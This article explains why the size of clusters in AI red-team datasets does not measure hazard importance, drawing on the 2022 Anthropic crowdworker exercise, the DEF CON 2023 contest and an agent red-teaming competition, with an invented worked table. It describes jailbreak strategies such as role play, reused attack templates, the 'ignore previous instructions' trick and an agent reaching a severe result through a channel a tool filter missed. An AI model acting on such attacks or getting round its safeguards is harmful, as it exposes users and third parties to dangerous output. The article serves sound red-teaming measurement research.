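# Cluster size and hazard importance in red-team data

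## Red-team attempts, clusters and hazards

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully so that its developer can find and fix its weak points. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to military war games, in which one team thought like the enemy, and then to computer security, where testers simulate break-ins to find a network's flaws. People can write the attacks themselves, or AI models can generate them automatically. Of the 228 published exercises and methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gathered in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 38 were manual and 190 automated.

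A large red-teaming exercise produces more material than people can read. One organiser of a red-teaming competition told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that it had produced over two million chats. Analysts therefore group similar records and count how many are in each group. These counts are useful but easy to misread, because the largest group contains the attempts red teamers made most often, which may be quite different from those that would do the most harm.

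### What one attempt looks like

An *attempt* is one conversation or task in which a red teamer tries to make a system behave harmfully, whether or not they succeed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran between November 2021 and June 2022. The exercise is old for this field but documented in unusual detail. In it, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks.

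A worker wrote a short description of the planned attack, then opened a conversation with an AI assistant. The model behind the assistant varied at random in size and safety training, and the worker did not know which one was answering. At every turn the interface offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations ended within four turns. The worker then rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each task consisted of five conversations, and Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task. By their own ratings, workers succeeded about 35% of the time. The *success rate* for one kind of attempt is the share of those attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour.

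The researchers deliberately kept the instructions loose. They asked workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", suggested a few topics, and asked for creativity and one subject per conversation, but left "harmful" undefined. They also told workers to stay within their own tolerance for unpleasant material and to avoid any topic they found upsetting. Each of the 38,961 records therefore partly reflects what one paid worker chose to try.

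### How attempts become clusters

A *cluster* is a set of attempts that an algorithm or a human coder has grouped as similar. Its *size*, or count, is the number of attempts in it.

In the automated route, a language model first converts each transcript into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Transcripts with similar content tend to get similar lists, so when analysts treat each list as the coordinates of a point, similar attempts tend to lie close together. The space has too many dimensions to look at, so analysts often flatten it to two with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours near each other.

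Ganguli and colleagues mapped all their transcripts. They averaged the vectors from one layer of their largest, 52-billion-parameter model, reduced the result to two dimensions with UMAP, and plotted each attempt as a point coloured by how successful the red-teamer had rated it. They then read attempts from across the map and marked regions that shared a theme by hand. Some groups were predictable, such as requests for discriminatory or offensive remarks. A small cluster about animal abuse and another of clever, indirect attempts to obtain misinformation were less expected. A cluster of 916 attempts sought personal details such as addresses and social security numbers.

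An algorithm can also draw the borders between clusters. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) embedded and flattened dialogues from four collections, including a sample of Anthropic's, then repeatedly merged nearby clusters until 20 remained. They chose 20 so that people could still inspect the results, so the number is not an estimate of how many kinds of attack exist. Two reviewers independently named each cluster, and a third helped settle the two on which they disagreed.

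The other route skips the vectors and has people tag the transcripts. Ganguli and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000, half from conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model that they had merely prompted to be helpful and harmless, half from a version that they had trained for this with human feedback. Three reviewers read each transcript and could attach up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers had compiled the tag list from published taxonomies of harm, from industry rules for content moderation, and from reading the 100 most harmful conversations in the set. Since three reviewers with two tags each can attach six, one attempt can count towards several topics. (The same reviewers also judged whether each attack had worked, and often disagreed.)

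### Reading the order of the bars

Ganguli and colleagues published the tag counts as a bar chart. The five commonest tags were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were less common. "Other" was also frequent, so the researchers concluded that no fixed list of tags was likely to be complete.

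The bars count how often reviewers recognised a topic in conversations whose subjects the workers had chosen themselves. They don't rank hazards by importance, though a chart sorted by length makes that easy to assume without noticing. Read as a ranking, the chart would make bullying a more important hazard than child abuse and put terrorism near animal abuse, which hardly anyone would defend. Workers had explicit permission to avoid a subject they found too distressing, such as child abuse, and this could shorten its bar however grave the harm. The counts also depend on who did the most work, since a minority of the workers made most of the attempts.

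Ganguli and colleagues collected the tags "to get a sense" of the harms that workers were after. They called their analysis of the data preliminary and did not present the chart as a ranking. In the accompanying datasheet, they warn users not to treat the data as a comprehensive set of possible harms or attacks. They also identify gaps. They saw no worker ask for a malicious program, although their models had been trained partly on Python code. Their own staff had found that the assistant would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data lacked that type of attack. In such cases, a count of zero reflects who the workers were and what they were instructed to do, and is almost no evidence about the hazard.

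Even within the chart, more common types of attack did not always succeed more often. Among the five most common tags, the success rate was relatively high for non-violent unethical behaviour, which Ganguli and colleagues list fourth. They suggest that these attacks may be subtler than the others.

### Hazard, severity, exposure and risk

Safety engineers have established terms for what the bars leave out. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and *risk* as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The IEC's online vocabulary has the same wording under Electropedia's *risk* (2013) and credits it to the guide's 1999 edition, so the definition has long been stable. It doesn't specify how to combine probability and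 severity, so it doesn't require multiplying them.

In the guide, probability depends in turn on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chances of then avoiding or limiting the harm. These terms were meant for products and systems in general, so they need some translating for a chatbot. A hazard becomes a kind of harmful behaviour that the system could show in use, such as giving working instructions for a poison. Exposure becomes how often people would make that kind of attempt against the system in real use. This includes attempts by malicious users, because drafters using the guide should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The success rate roughly indicates how often an attempt turns into a harmful event. As for avoiding the harm, a practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues pointed out that a model asked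 how to build a bomb may give inaccurate or fictional instructions that endanger nobody.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. The guide uses the word without defining it. Its definition of harm covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Hate speech and discrimination, the subjects of the two most common tags, don't fit this definition well. Anyone rating the severity of what a language model might say will need a scale from another source.

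Cluster size is none of these quantities. It most resembles exposure, since both are frequencies, but red teamers and ordinary users can behave very differently. Weidinger and colleagues compared their sample of Anthropic's conversations with conversations that users of a proprietary system had flagged for undesired behaviour. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 797 of the 3,767 Anthropic conversations and 13 of the 3,165 flagged ones. Advice and recommendations accounted for 20 and 954, respectively.

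The first of these contrasts may be misleading. A malicious user who gets what he asked for has little reason to flag the conversation, so 13 could greatly understate how often such requests occur. The second contrast is harder to dismiss. Advice was the largest of the 20 clusters among the conversations users complained about, but very few of the crowdworkers' attempts involved it.

### Why a crowd from 2022 still matters

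Researchers often reuse existing data, and full data sets are scarce, so a misread chart can do more damage than it would if every developer collected fresh data for every system. Of the three case studies compared in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), only the one with 38,961 attacks had a complete public release.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built on that release in *BeaverTails*. They started with more than 28,000 red-team prompts from Anthropic's set and one other, and kept only the opening question of each conversation. They had a small language model answer a selection of these questions several times each, then paid crowdworkers to label the answers against 14 categories of harm. Anthropic's paper was one of the main inspirations for the categories. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs but only 16,851 distinct prompts.

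A collection derived from the 2022 crowd's questions probably contains little on subjects the crowd seldom raised, and Ji and colleagues do describe animal abuse as one of their less prevalent themes. Anyone who notices such an imbalance can correct it, as Ji and colleagues did for one comparison of models by using 140 prompts spread evenly over the 14 categories.

Recent papers still use BeaverTails. *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses the BeaverTails test set to evaluate a model that detects harmful text. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses 625 of the dataset's unsafe examples in experiments on steering models towards constructive alternatives to flat refusal.

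Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with red-team data sets, of whom twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused a data set generally adopted its definitions of harm along with its prompts, and the researchers found that practitioners rarely challenged those definitions once they were in place. One interviewee, who used BeaverTails to develop new ways of probing models, noticed that most of its harmful requests were rewordings of the same few actions. Another considered a data set representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy, but the strength of that argument depends on the quality of the taxonomy.

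Some did exercise judgement. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Another, sampling from the AdvBench collection, favoured requests for illegal advice over fake news about celebrities because he thought the fake news less severe. He was informally ranking hazards through his choice of sample, and a later user who saw only the resulting counts could not tell his judgement from a fact about the world.

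Fifteen of the study's 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so it offers little evidence about what large developers do internally. It also does not show people reusing Anthropic's data set directly. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list that set among four widely used ones, but the cases of reuse they describe involve others. The visible link between the 2022 crowd and these interviewees is indirect, through BeaverTails.

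Feffer and colleagues later used the 2022 instructions as one of five real templates. They had a language model rewrite each template to name different harms, then ran 22,500 automated attacks, keeping the attacking model and method the same. Properties of the instructions, including their length and how narrowly they named the harm, predicted how often the attacks succeeded. They conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", because instructions limit in advance which harms an exercise can reveal.

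## Why the number of attempts does not measure risk

Suppose red teamers make *N* attempts, and let *q* be the chance that any one of them is of a particular kind, such as an attempt to make the system insult somebody. The expected size of that cluster is:

cluster size = *N* × *q*

Red teamers differ in taste, so *q* is an average over everyone's attempts. The risk from the same kind of attempt, once the public can use the system, has other ingredients:

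risk = exposure × success rate × harm per success

Exposure here is the number of such attempts per million real conversations. Harm per success is an average over all successes, including those that cause no harm, such as bomb instructions that nobody follows. One way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm, or the long-run average per million conversations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this product for cyberattacks, counting attempts per year. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and proposes a similar product of failure rate, prevalence in real use and severity.

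The risk formula includes neither *N* nor *q*. A cluster tends to be larger if its *q* is higher, but it carries more risk if the product of its exposure, success rate and harm is higher. Ranking clusters by size is sure to match ranking them by risk only if *q* always increases with this product, meaning that red teamers always choose the riskier kind of attempt more often. A bar twice as long would mean twice the risk only if *q* were proportional to the product.

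Red teamers might choose that way if they knew the risks and cared about nothing else, but in practice they have other motives. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues favoured illegal suggestions partly because they were "most straightforward". Researchers can also fix *q* by design. Trained annotators wrote the prompts for *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) to cover four categories of harm at four levels of severity, so the paper warns that its 1,250 prompt-response pairs don't estimate how common each harm is in natural traffic.

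Risk can also change while the number of attempts stays the same. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a model update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. If the remaining failures are as harmful as before, the risk from those conversations falls by the same percentage, but a cluster of attempts collected before the update still contains the same number. Exposure can also change without affecting the count when a developer changes who has access to a model. Anterola and colleagues scale expected harm up or down according to whether a company releases a model's weights, offers the model to the public online, or restricts it to trusted users.

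### Six invented clusters

The data set below is invented, including the harm units. It contains 10,000 attempts in six clusters. One harm unit is the harm done by one successful insult.

| Invented cluster | Attempts | Exposure per million conversations | Success rate | Harm units per success | Risk per million conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Insults | 4,200 | 400 | 0.10 | 1 | 40 |
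| B. Cheating and petty fraud | 2,600 | 900 | 0.30 | 3 | 810 |
| C. Misinformation | 1,900 | 300 | 0.25 | 10 | 750 |
| D. Personal data | 1,180 | 100 | 0.05 | 20 | 100 |
| E. Encouraging self-harm | 112 | 200 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| F. Mass-casualty weapons | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 |

For A, 400 people in a million conversations try to get insults out of the system, and 40 succeed. Each success does one unit of harm, so the risk is 40. For F, one person in a million conversations asks for help with a weapon, and one such request in eight works. Each success does a million units of harm, so the risk averages 125,000 per million conversations.

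From highest to lowest, the clusters rank A, B, C, D, E, F by attempts and F, E, B, C, D, A by risk. E and F together account for only 120 of the 10,000 invented attempts (1.2%) but almost 99% of the risk.

If the red teamers had matched real use perfectly, so that every cluster's share of attempts equalled its share of exposure, they would have made fewer attempts at insults and more at self-harm. F would still have come last, with about five attempts instead of eight. It is also last when exposure is multiplied by success rate, which gives 270 successes per million conversations for B, 75 for C, 40 for A, 20 for E, 5 for D and 0.125 for F. F moves up only when the harm column is included as well.

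### How much rests on one success in eight

The success rate for F comes from one success in eight attempts, so it is very uncertain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends reporting an exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval with such figures. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which eight attempts would have a 2.5% chance of producing at least one success, and the upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of producing at most one. For one success in eight attempts, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 53%.

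With the other invented numbers held fixed, F's risk could therefore lie anywhere between roughly 3,200 and 527,000. It falls below E's 20,000 if the true success rate is under 2%, which the interval allows. Falling below B's 810 would take a rate under about 0.08%, and the interval excludes that. The data thus support putting F above B, though not F's lead over E. (E has an interval too. Its rate rounds 11 successes in 112, which gives about 5% to 17% and a risk between 10,000 and 34,000.)

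The calculation treats the eight attempts as independent, which they may not be. If one expert made them all and adjusted each one after seeing the result of the previous one, Kaur would count the series as one trial, and the interval above would be too narrow.

Exposure is even harder to estimate, because eight attempts in an exercise are no evidence of how often people will ask the deployed system for a weapon. If the rate were one in ten million conversations instead of one in a million, F's risk would be 12,500, which is below E's but still far above B's. Anterola and colleagues had this problem with real hazards. They could put illustrative numbers, which they called their own priors, into their formula for cyberattacks, but they found the evidence on biological misuse too limited to support any quantitative threshold.

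### What the harm units decide

The harm values in the invented table span a factor of a million, while exposure multiplied by success rate spans a factor of about two thousand. If every success did the same harm, the order would be B, C, A, E, D, F, with weapons last. The result therefore depends mostly on assumed severity, which nobody could have inferred from the attempts.

That assumption makes one success in F a million times as bad as an insult. F would drop below E if the ratio were less than 160,000, below B if it were less than 6,480, and to last place only if it were less than 320. Someone who thinks help with a mass-casualty weapon is at least ten thousand times as bad as an insult can therefore disagree with the table's exact figure and still rank F above all four of the largest clusters. How to choose such values, and whether numbers of this kind are appropriate at all, are questions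 for severity rating.

Even when courts put a dollar value on a harm, the amount varies widely. Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly damages from an AI model reproducing copyrighted text on a hypothetical platform with a thousand daily users, each sending about ten queries. They multiplied the yearly number of queries, the share that use known tricks to get around the model's safeguards, the share of those that succeed, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and the size of a typical award. The result was on the order of $10,000 a year. In their data on 202 US copyright cases from 2011 to 2020, a typical award was about $32,000, but the range they considered ran from $345 to $2.9 million. Using the top of that range would multiply the yearly estimate by about 90 with no change in the model's behavior. They offer the calculation only as an illustration. They had no estimate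 of how many of the tricks concern copyright, so they used the share for tricks of every kind.

The formula also assumes that two successes do twice the harm of one, but Yu and colleagues point out that doubling a model's failures on extremism may more than double the harm, since some harms spread through society. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, because people can commit fraud or insult each other unaided. The invented table doesn't subtract this harm, and doing so could change the order again.

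### Success relative to what mix of goals?

Red-team reports often give an overall success rate alongside the cluster sizes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate means little until someone states what it estimates. They compare it to the survival rate in a clinical trial, which matters mainly as an estimate for a wider population of patients. They call the red-teaming equivalent of that population a probabilistic threat model. It consists of the criteria for success, the conditions under which attackers work, and a *goal distribution*, which is how likely each harmful request is among all those that attackers might make.

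The invented data show that the goal distribution affects the overall success rate even when the system stays the same. Across all six clusters, 1,746 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 17.5%. Weighting the same six success rates by exposure in real use gives 21.6%, and weighting them equally gives 15.4%.

The argument applies more strongly to counts. The clusters' shares of the attempts are the goal distribution of the exercise, or an estimate of it. In the invented data, the 42% share for insults reflects the red teamers and their instructions. A success rate at least depends on how the system responded, but the count would be the same if all 4,200 attempts had failed, unless the red teamers had noticed and switched to something else.

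An analyst who infers real users' goals from the crowd's needs some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur makes the equivalent point about clean test results. A system can pass every test and still fail often in use, because the requests that break it may be common among users but almost absent from the test. For the same reason, a type of request with a low count in red-team data may be common among users.

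Kaur also compared test prompts with real ones. Prompts within two standard attack collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19, depending on the method. Their average similarity to 9,089 real queries from a public set of chatbot conversations was about 0.06. So the collections don't resemble ordinary use, though their makers never intended them to. They may resemble real attacks quite well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to check them against, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

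Chouldechova and colleagues say their argument does not apply when the purpose of red teaming is to prove that a behaviour is possible, because a single example proves this whatever the mix of goals. The one success in F is therefore still useful for that purpose.

### Why success is no substitute for severity

An analyst who has given up on counts may turn to success rates, which at least provide some information about the system. In Anthropic's policy brief on its 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues note that red teamers rated attacks involving misinformation as more successful than attacks involving digital piracy. They suggest that developers could use such findings to direct monitoring and mitigation towards "areas with high-risk vulnerabilities".

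A high success rate is a good reason to look at a weakness, but on its own it doesn't make the weakness high-risk. In the invented data, sorting by success rate puts cheating and petty fraud first, misinformation second, and encouraging self-harm level with insults. The brief's own example is an easy case, since many people would consider misinformation worse than piracy whatever their success rates. The ratings also came from the attackers themselves. The brief does include severity elsewhere, when it asks developers to quantify both the "magnitude and likelihood" of unexpected impacts, but it leaves severity out when it goes from success to priority.

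Less harmful prompts may even succeed more often, because a system is more likely to comply when there is less reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to compare attack methods. Without any attack, the prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% or more of the time in some categories, including adult content. One of the adult-content prompts asked for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities. Ranking by success rate would have moved these categories towards the top because their requests were mild.

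Many red-teaming papers report how often attacks succeed but not how harmful the outputs are. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 76 red-teaming papers and found that 87% used success rates, while 28% used scores for how harmful the output was. Nearly a third did not define "harmful". Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety benchmarks, where only 36 of 210 distinguish levels of severity.

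*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that can use software tools, in which a filter on those tools reduced the attack success rate to zero. One episode, 2% of the total, still reached severity level 4 on a scale whose recorded results went up to 6, because the agent got there through a different channel. One episode is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an attack success rate of zero can coexist with a serious result. The success rate can also miss improvements, because it counts mild and grave failures alike. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that models trained to give a safe partial answer, instead of simply refusing, tended to produce less severe content when they failed.

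### What a large cluster is evidence of

The best argument for measuring risk by counts is that an attempt many people make can't take much skill to think of. If hundreds of people with no special training, working quickly, all arrive at the same kind of attempt, people who mean harm may well arrive at it too.

Experience at Microsoft lends this some support. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) found that basic techniques often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, or better. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that may have been built to evade an AI phishing detector, in which the attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that handwritten attacks circulate on online forums far more than computer-generated ones, because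 attackers have no reason to use elaborate methods when inexpensive ones work. They therefore advise red teams to prioritise simple techniques, which real adversaries are more likely to try. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) similarly found that most reported cases of real misuse exploited easily accessible features and needed minimal technical expertise. Skilled misuse may be harder to detect, however, and so less likely to appear in such reports.

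This is a reasonable argument for treating a large cluster as weak evidence of exposure. The invented example assumes that pattern, so sorting by exposure instead of attempts only swaps A with B and D with E. But the argument has a gap, because Microsoft's evidence is mostly about *techniques*, the ways attackers get round safeguards, while clusters of the kind described so far mostly group attempts by *topic*. Real attackers' preference for easy methods doesn't show that they want the same things as a paid crowd. A fraudster and a bored crowdworker may use the same trick for different ends. Counts of techniques are therefore more likely to reflect real use than counts of topics.

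Much exposure also involves no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish users who deliberately break safeguards from users who trigger harmful output by accident, and consider the accidental case probably worse even when the output is the same. For this reason, their team role-plays distressed users. Someone in despair who confides in a chatbot adds to the exposure for self-harm without attacking the system, and people told to attack it have little reason to imitate such a user.

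None of this evidence shows how severe the harm from an attack would be. Bullwinkel and colleagues choose targets by the harm a system could do where it is used, not by ease. Their first lesson is to start from that harm and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. They give the example of one language model used for both creative writing and summarising patient records. The same attack could be equally easy in both uses but matter far more in the second.

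Records of real use, when available, are better evidence of exposure than any red-team count. Yu and colleagues took the prevalence of several kinds of content from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. Sexual content made up 5.9%, violence and extremism 0.8%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%. They multiplied these shares by the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse test prompts on the same subjects. The failure rates for sexual content and violence were close, at 19% and 15%, but the weighted estimates were about 11,500 and 1,200 harmful responses per million queries. The estimate for self-harm was about 11.

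Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat's users are not a representative sample, so these figures are rough. They treat the figures as estimates of how often people would encounter each kind of content, and consider severity separately before describing anything as risk. Self-harm is the least frequent of the four, so an analyst who considered only frequency would give it the least attention.

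## Finding out what made a cluster large

A large cluster is evidence of exposure only if many people arrived at the same kind of attempt independently, and even then the evidence is weak. A cluster can also be large because a couple of people had a reason to repeat themselves, or because of a prize, a popular trick or a line in the instructions. Only some of these causes are also present in real use. For example, real attackers also prefer what is easy, but they aren't paid per batch of five conversations.

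### Ease and difficulty

The effect of ease is clearest when everyone gets the same list of tasks. In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight chatbots in a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release, says that each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 tasks as they could, which is under two and a half minutes per task for anyone trying all of them. The tasks appeared in random order, so order shouldn't explain which ones people spent time on.

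Contestants pursued some goals far more often than others. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,350 conversations aimed at extracting a hidden credit card number and 1,668 aimed at getting a wrong answer in maths. In 275, contestants sought false information about citizens' rights, such as a claim that could change how a reader votes or files taxes. In the smallest group, of 191, they tried to show a model overcorrecting, meaning that it answered similar questions about a minority and a majority group inconsistently.

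Ease explains part of the difference in cluster size. ITPro Today took success rates for eight of the tasks from the organisers' 2024 report. Judges accepted 76% of submissions on faulty maths, 61% on invented geography, and more than half on the credit card task and on a task about gaining administrator rights to a network. These four also drew the most conversations of the eight. Among the other four, easier tasks did not always draw more conversations. Legal misinformation succeeded 45% of the time and drew 435 conversations, while getting a model to call one group of people less valuable than another succeeded only 24% of the time and drew 773. Overcorrection, at 40%, was not the hardest task, but proving it required collecting answers about both groups, which may have put contestants off in a 50-minute session.

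These rates are shares of the conversations contestants submitted, and contestants submitted a conversation only when they thought it had worked. The slides list 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702. (ITPro Today gives 2,702 as the number of submissions.) The accepted submissions make up 42% of all submissions, though the slides give 45%, and about 15% of all 17,469 conversations. The contest also produced 164,208 messages. Before asking why a cluster is large, an analyst should check whether its size is a count of messages, conversations, submissions or accepted submissions.

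Difficulty can enlarge a cluster too, because people who fail try again. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise in which 127 remote workers attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and a more robust variant of it for bounties. They made about 33 tries per task against the original and succeeded on 36% of tasks, compared with 52 tries and 12% for the variant. An analyst who counted every try would have about 8,900 records for the original and 13,900 for the variant, so the variant would have the larger cluster even though it failed less often.

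*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found similar persistence among people attempting security puzzles on the Crucible platform. They spent a median of 22 minutes on puzzles they solved and 42 minutes on puzzles they didn't. The success rate per submission ranged from 28% on the easiest puzzle to 0.03% on the hardest. If every submission to a puzzle had the same independent chance of success, one success would take an average of about four submissions on the easiest and more than 3,000 on the hardest.

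A cluster can be large because the task is easy, which tends to attract more attackers, or because it is hard, which tends to make each attacker try more times. The total number of attempts doesn't distinguish these cases, but the number of distinct attackers helps.

### Familiar tricks and fun

Unpaid attackers choose targets for their own reasons. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly in their own time. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked each interviewee for more names. Most did it for fun, and curiosity was another strong motive. Many also mentioned the social credit for a good post. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and estimated that 100,000 people saw the result.

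Many were also worried about harm, the only motive on this list that would lead people towards grave hazards. But they disagreed about which hazards were grave, and several doubted that the most publicized outputs, such as offensive language, were the most harmful.

Ideas also spread from person to person. One interviewee described the scene as perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who adopted each other's ideas and played with the same one "over and over". Inie and colleagues list eight stock games in which the player tries to get the model to do something specific, such as give a recipe for methamphetamine, explain how to raise the dead or recommend cannibalism. Five of the eight came from a single interviewee, who had challenged friends and family to play. If a dozen people play the same game, their attacks can form a cluster that reflects only one idea.

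A familiar trick can stay popular even when it doesn't work. ITPro Today reports that DEF CON contestants told a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions 580 times and never succeeded, so easy success can't explain the attempts. The contest rules probably prompted some of them, because one of the 21 tasks asked contestants to reproduce a known trick and the organisers supplied a handout of such tricks.

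The interviews can't show how much of any cluster comes from each motive. Inie and colleagues gave few counts because they wanted to map the range of motives, and they spoke to enthusiasts in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. Enjoyment isn't confined to enthusiasts, since the paid crowdworkers surveyed by Ganguli and colleagues also enjoyed the task.

### Pay by the batch

In the 2022 data, about 50 of roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attempts. Those 50 averaged about 620 attempts each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30.

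Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum per batch, so anyone who finished sooner earned more per hour. Some of them used a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed only X and Y. With 40 groups and 26 letters, that template yields 1,040 attempts. Ganguli and colleagues considered such attempts low in quality and linked them to the incentive to complete more tasks in less time. They do not report how many there were, so the share of the long bar for hate speech and offensive language that came from templates is unknown.

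The same project paid hourly wages to the reviewers who tagged the finished transcripts. Professionals who protect people from harmful content had advised this because strict quotas make reading such material more stressful. Hourly pay also helps the analyst, because workers gain nothing by padding the data.

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the prolific workers had distorted their main results, which compare models of different sizes and with different safety training. They refitted the comparison with a separate term for each worker's ability, and the results held. Randomly assigning models to workers partly protects that comparison from one person's habits, but it doesn't protect the topic counts, because the workers chose the topics themselves.

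### Instructions and the topics they leave out

To protect their workers, Ganguli and colleagues let them avoid upsetting topics, which may have kept some clusters small. Their loose instructions also left gaps. For example, no one asked the model for malicious code. They note that they could have told workers such attacks counted, but had preferred to give fewer instructions and leave room for creativity. They add that experts in the relevant fields might have thought of code without being told.

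The other gap was role play, such as the staff's request that the assistant enter "4chan mode", named after a message board notorious for offensive posts. By the following year role play was a standard technique. The organisers' summary of the DEF CON contest, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists it among the successful strategies. ITPro Today adds that the chatbots mostly resisted the best-known versions, such as playing an evil twin. An analyst who concluded from the zero in the 2022 data that role play didn't matter would have been wrong within about a year.

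A fixed list of tasks prevents some gaps in coverage and creates others. The DEF CON organisers based their 21 tasks on a White House document on citizens' rights in the age of AI, so the contest produced 1,114 conversations about spying on people, a subject participants might have neglected if they had chosen their own topics. But no task named weapons, self-harm or child abuse.

### What prizes reward

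Contestants who want to win will favour the tasks with the best return on their time:

expected points per minute = points for a success × chance of success ÷ minutes per try

Severity affects cluster size only if the organisers build it into the points. The DEF CON organisers varied the points somewhat. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) reports that contestants earned 20 points for a false claim about a political figure or for defaming a celebrity, and 50 for bias against a group. The higher reward doesn't seem to have attracted many more conversations. The two bias tasks had 773 and 720, compared with 741 for political misinformation and 566 for defamation.

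The formula may explain why. Judges accepted 24% of submissions on one of the 50-point bias tasks, so each submission earned 12 points on average. A 20-point task earns more per submission if over 60% succeed, even before accounting for time. The winner collected 510 points from 21 accepted submissions, or about 24 each, so he can't have relied on the 50-point tasks. He called the contest "just really fun" and won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

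Two years later, a much larger contest used a different scheme. In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and each was called a break.

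In Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, half of the $171,800 in prizes went to the people with the most breaks. A break counted once for each combination of user, model and behaviour, so repeating an attack on the same model for the same behaviour would have earned nothing more. The easiest way to gain another point was to reuse a successful trick on another model or behaviour.

Many contestants' attacks carried over in this way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found groups of almost identical attacks that worked on at least five behaviours and two models. One template with a blank for the harmful task succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. A count of breaks therefore depends on how many weaknesses the contestants found and how many places they tried each one.

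The count of breaks also ignored severity. One scenario had a shopping agent buy a gun for a user it knew to be 14 years old, and another kind of violation was doing all of a student's homework. The leaderboard for total breaks counted each as one break.

Gray Swan (2025) reports that the five leading contestants finished with exactly 924 breaks each and were ranked by speed. The tie suggests that they had hit a ceiling. 44 behaviours on 21 models makes 924, so they may have broken everything that was open to them. The scoring rule led contestants at that level to spread their effort across all combinations of model and behaviour, including the difficult ones. Contestants with only a few free evenings had more reason to stick to the easy ones.

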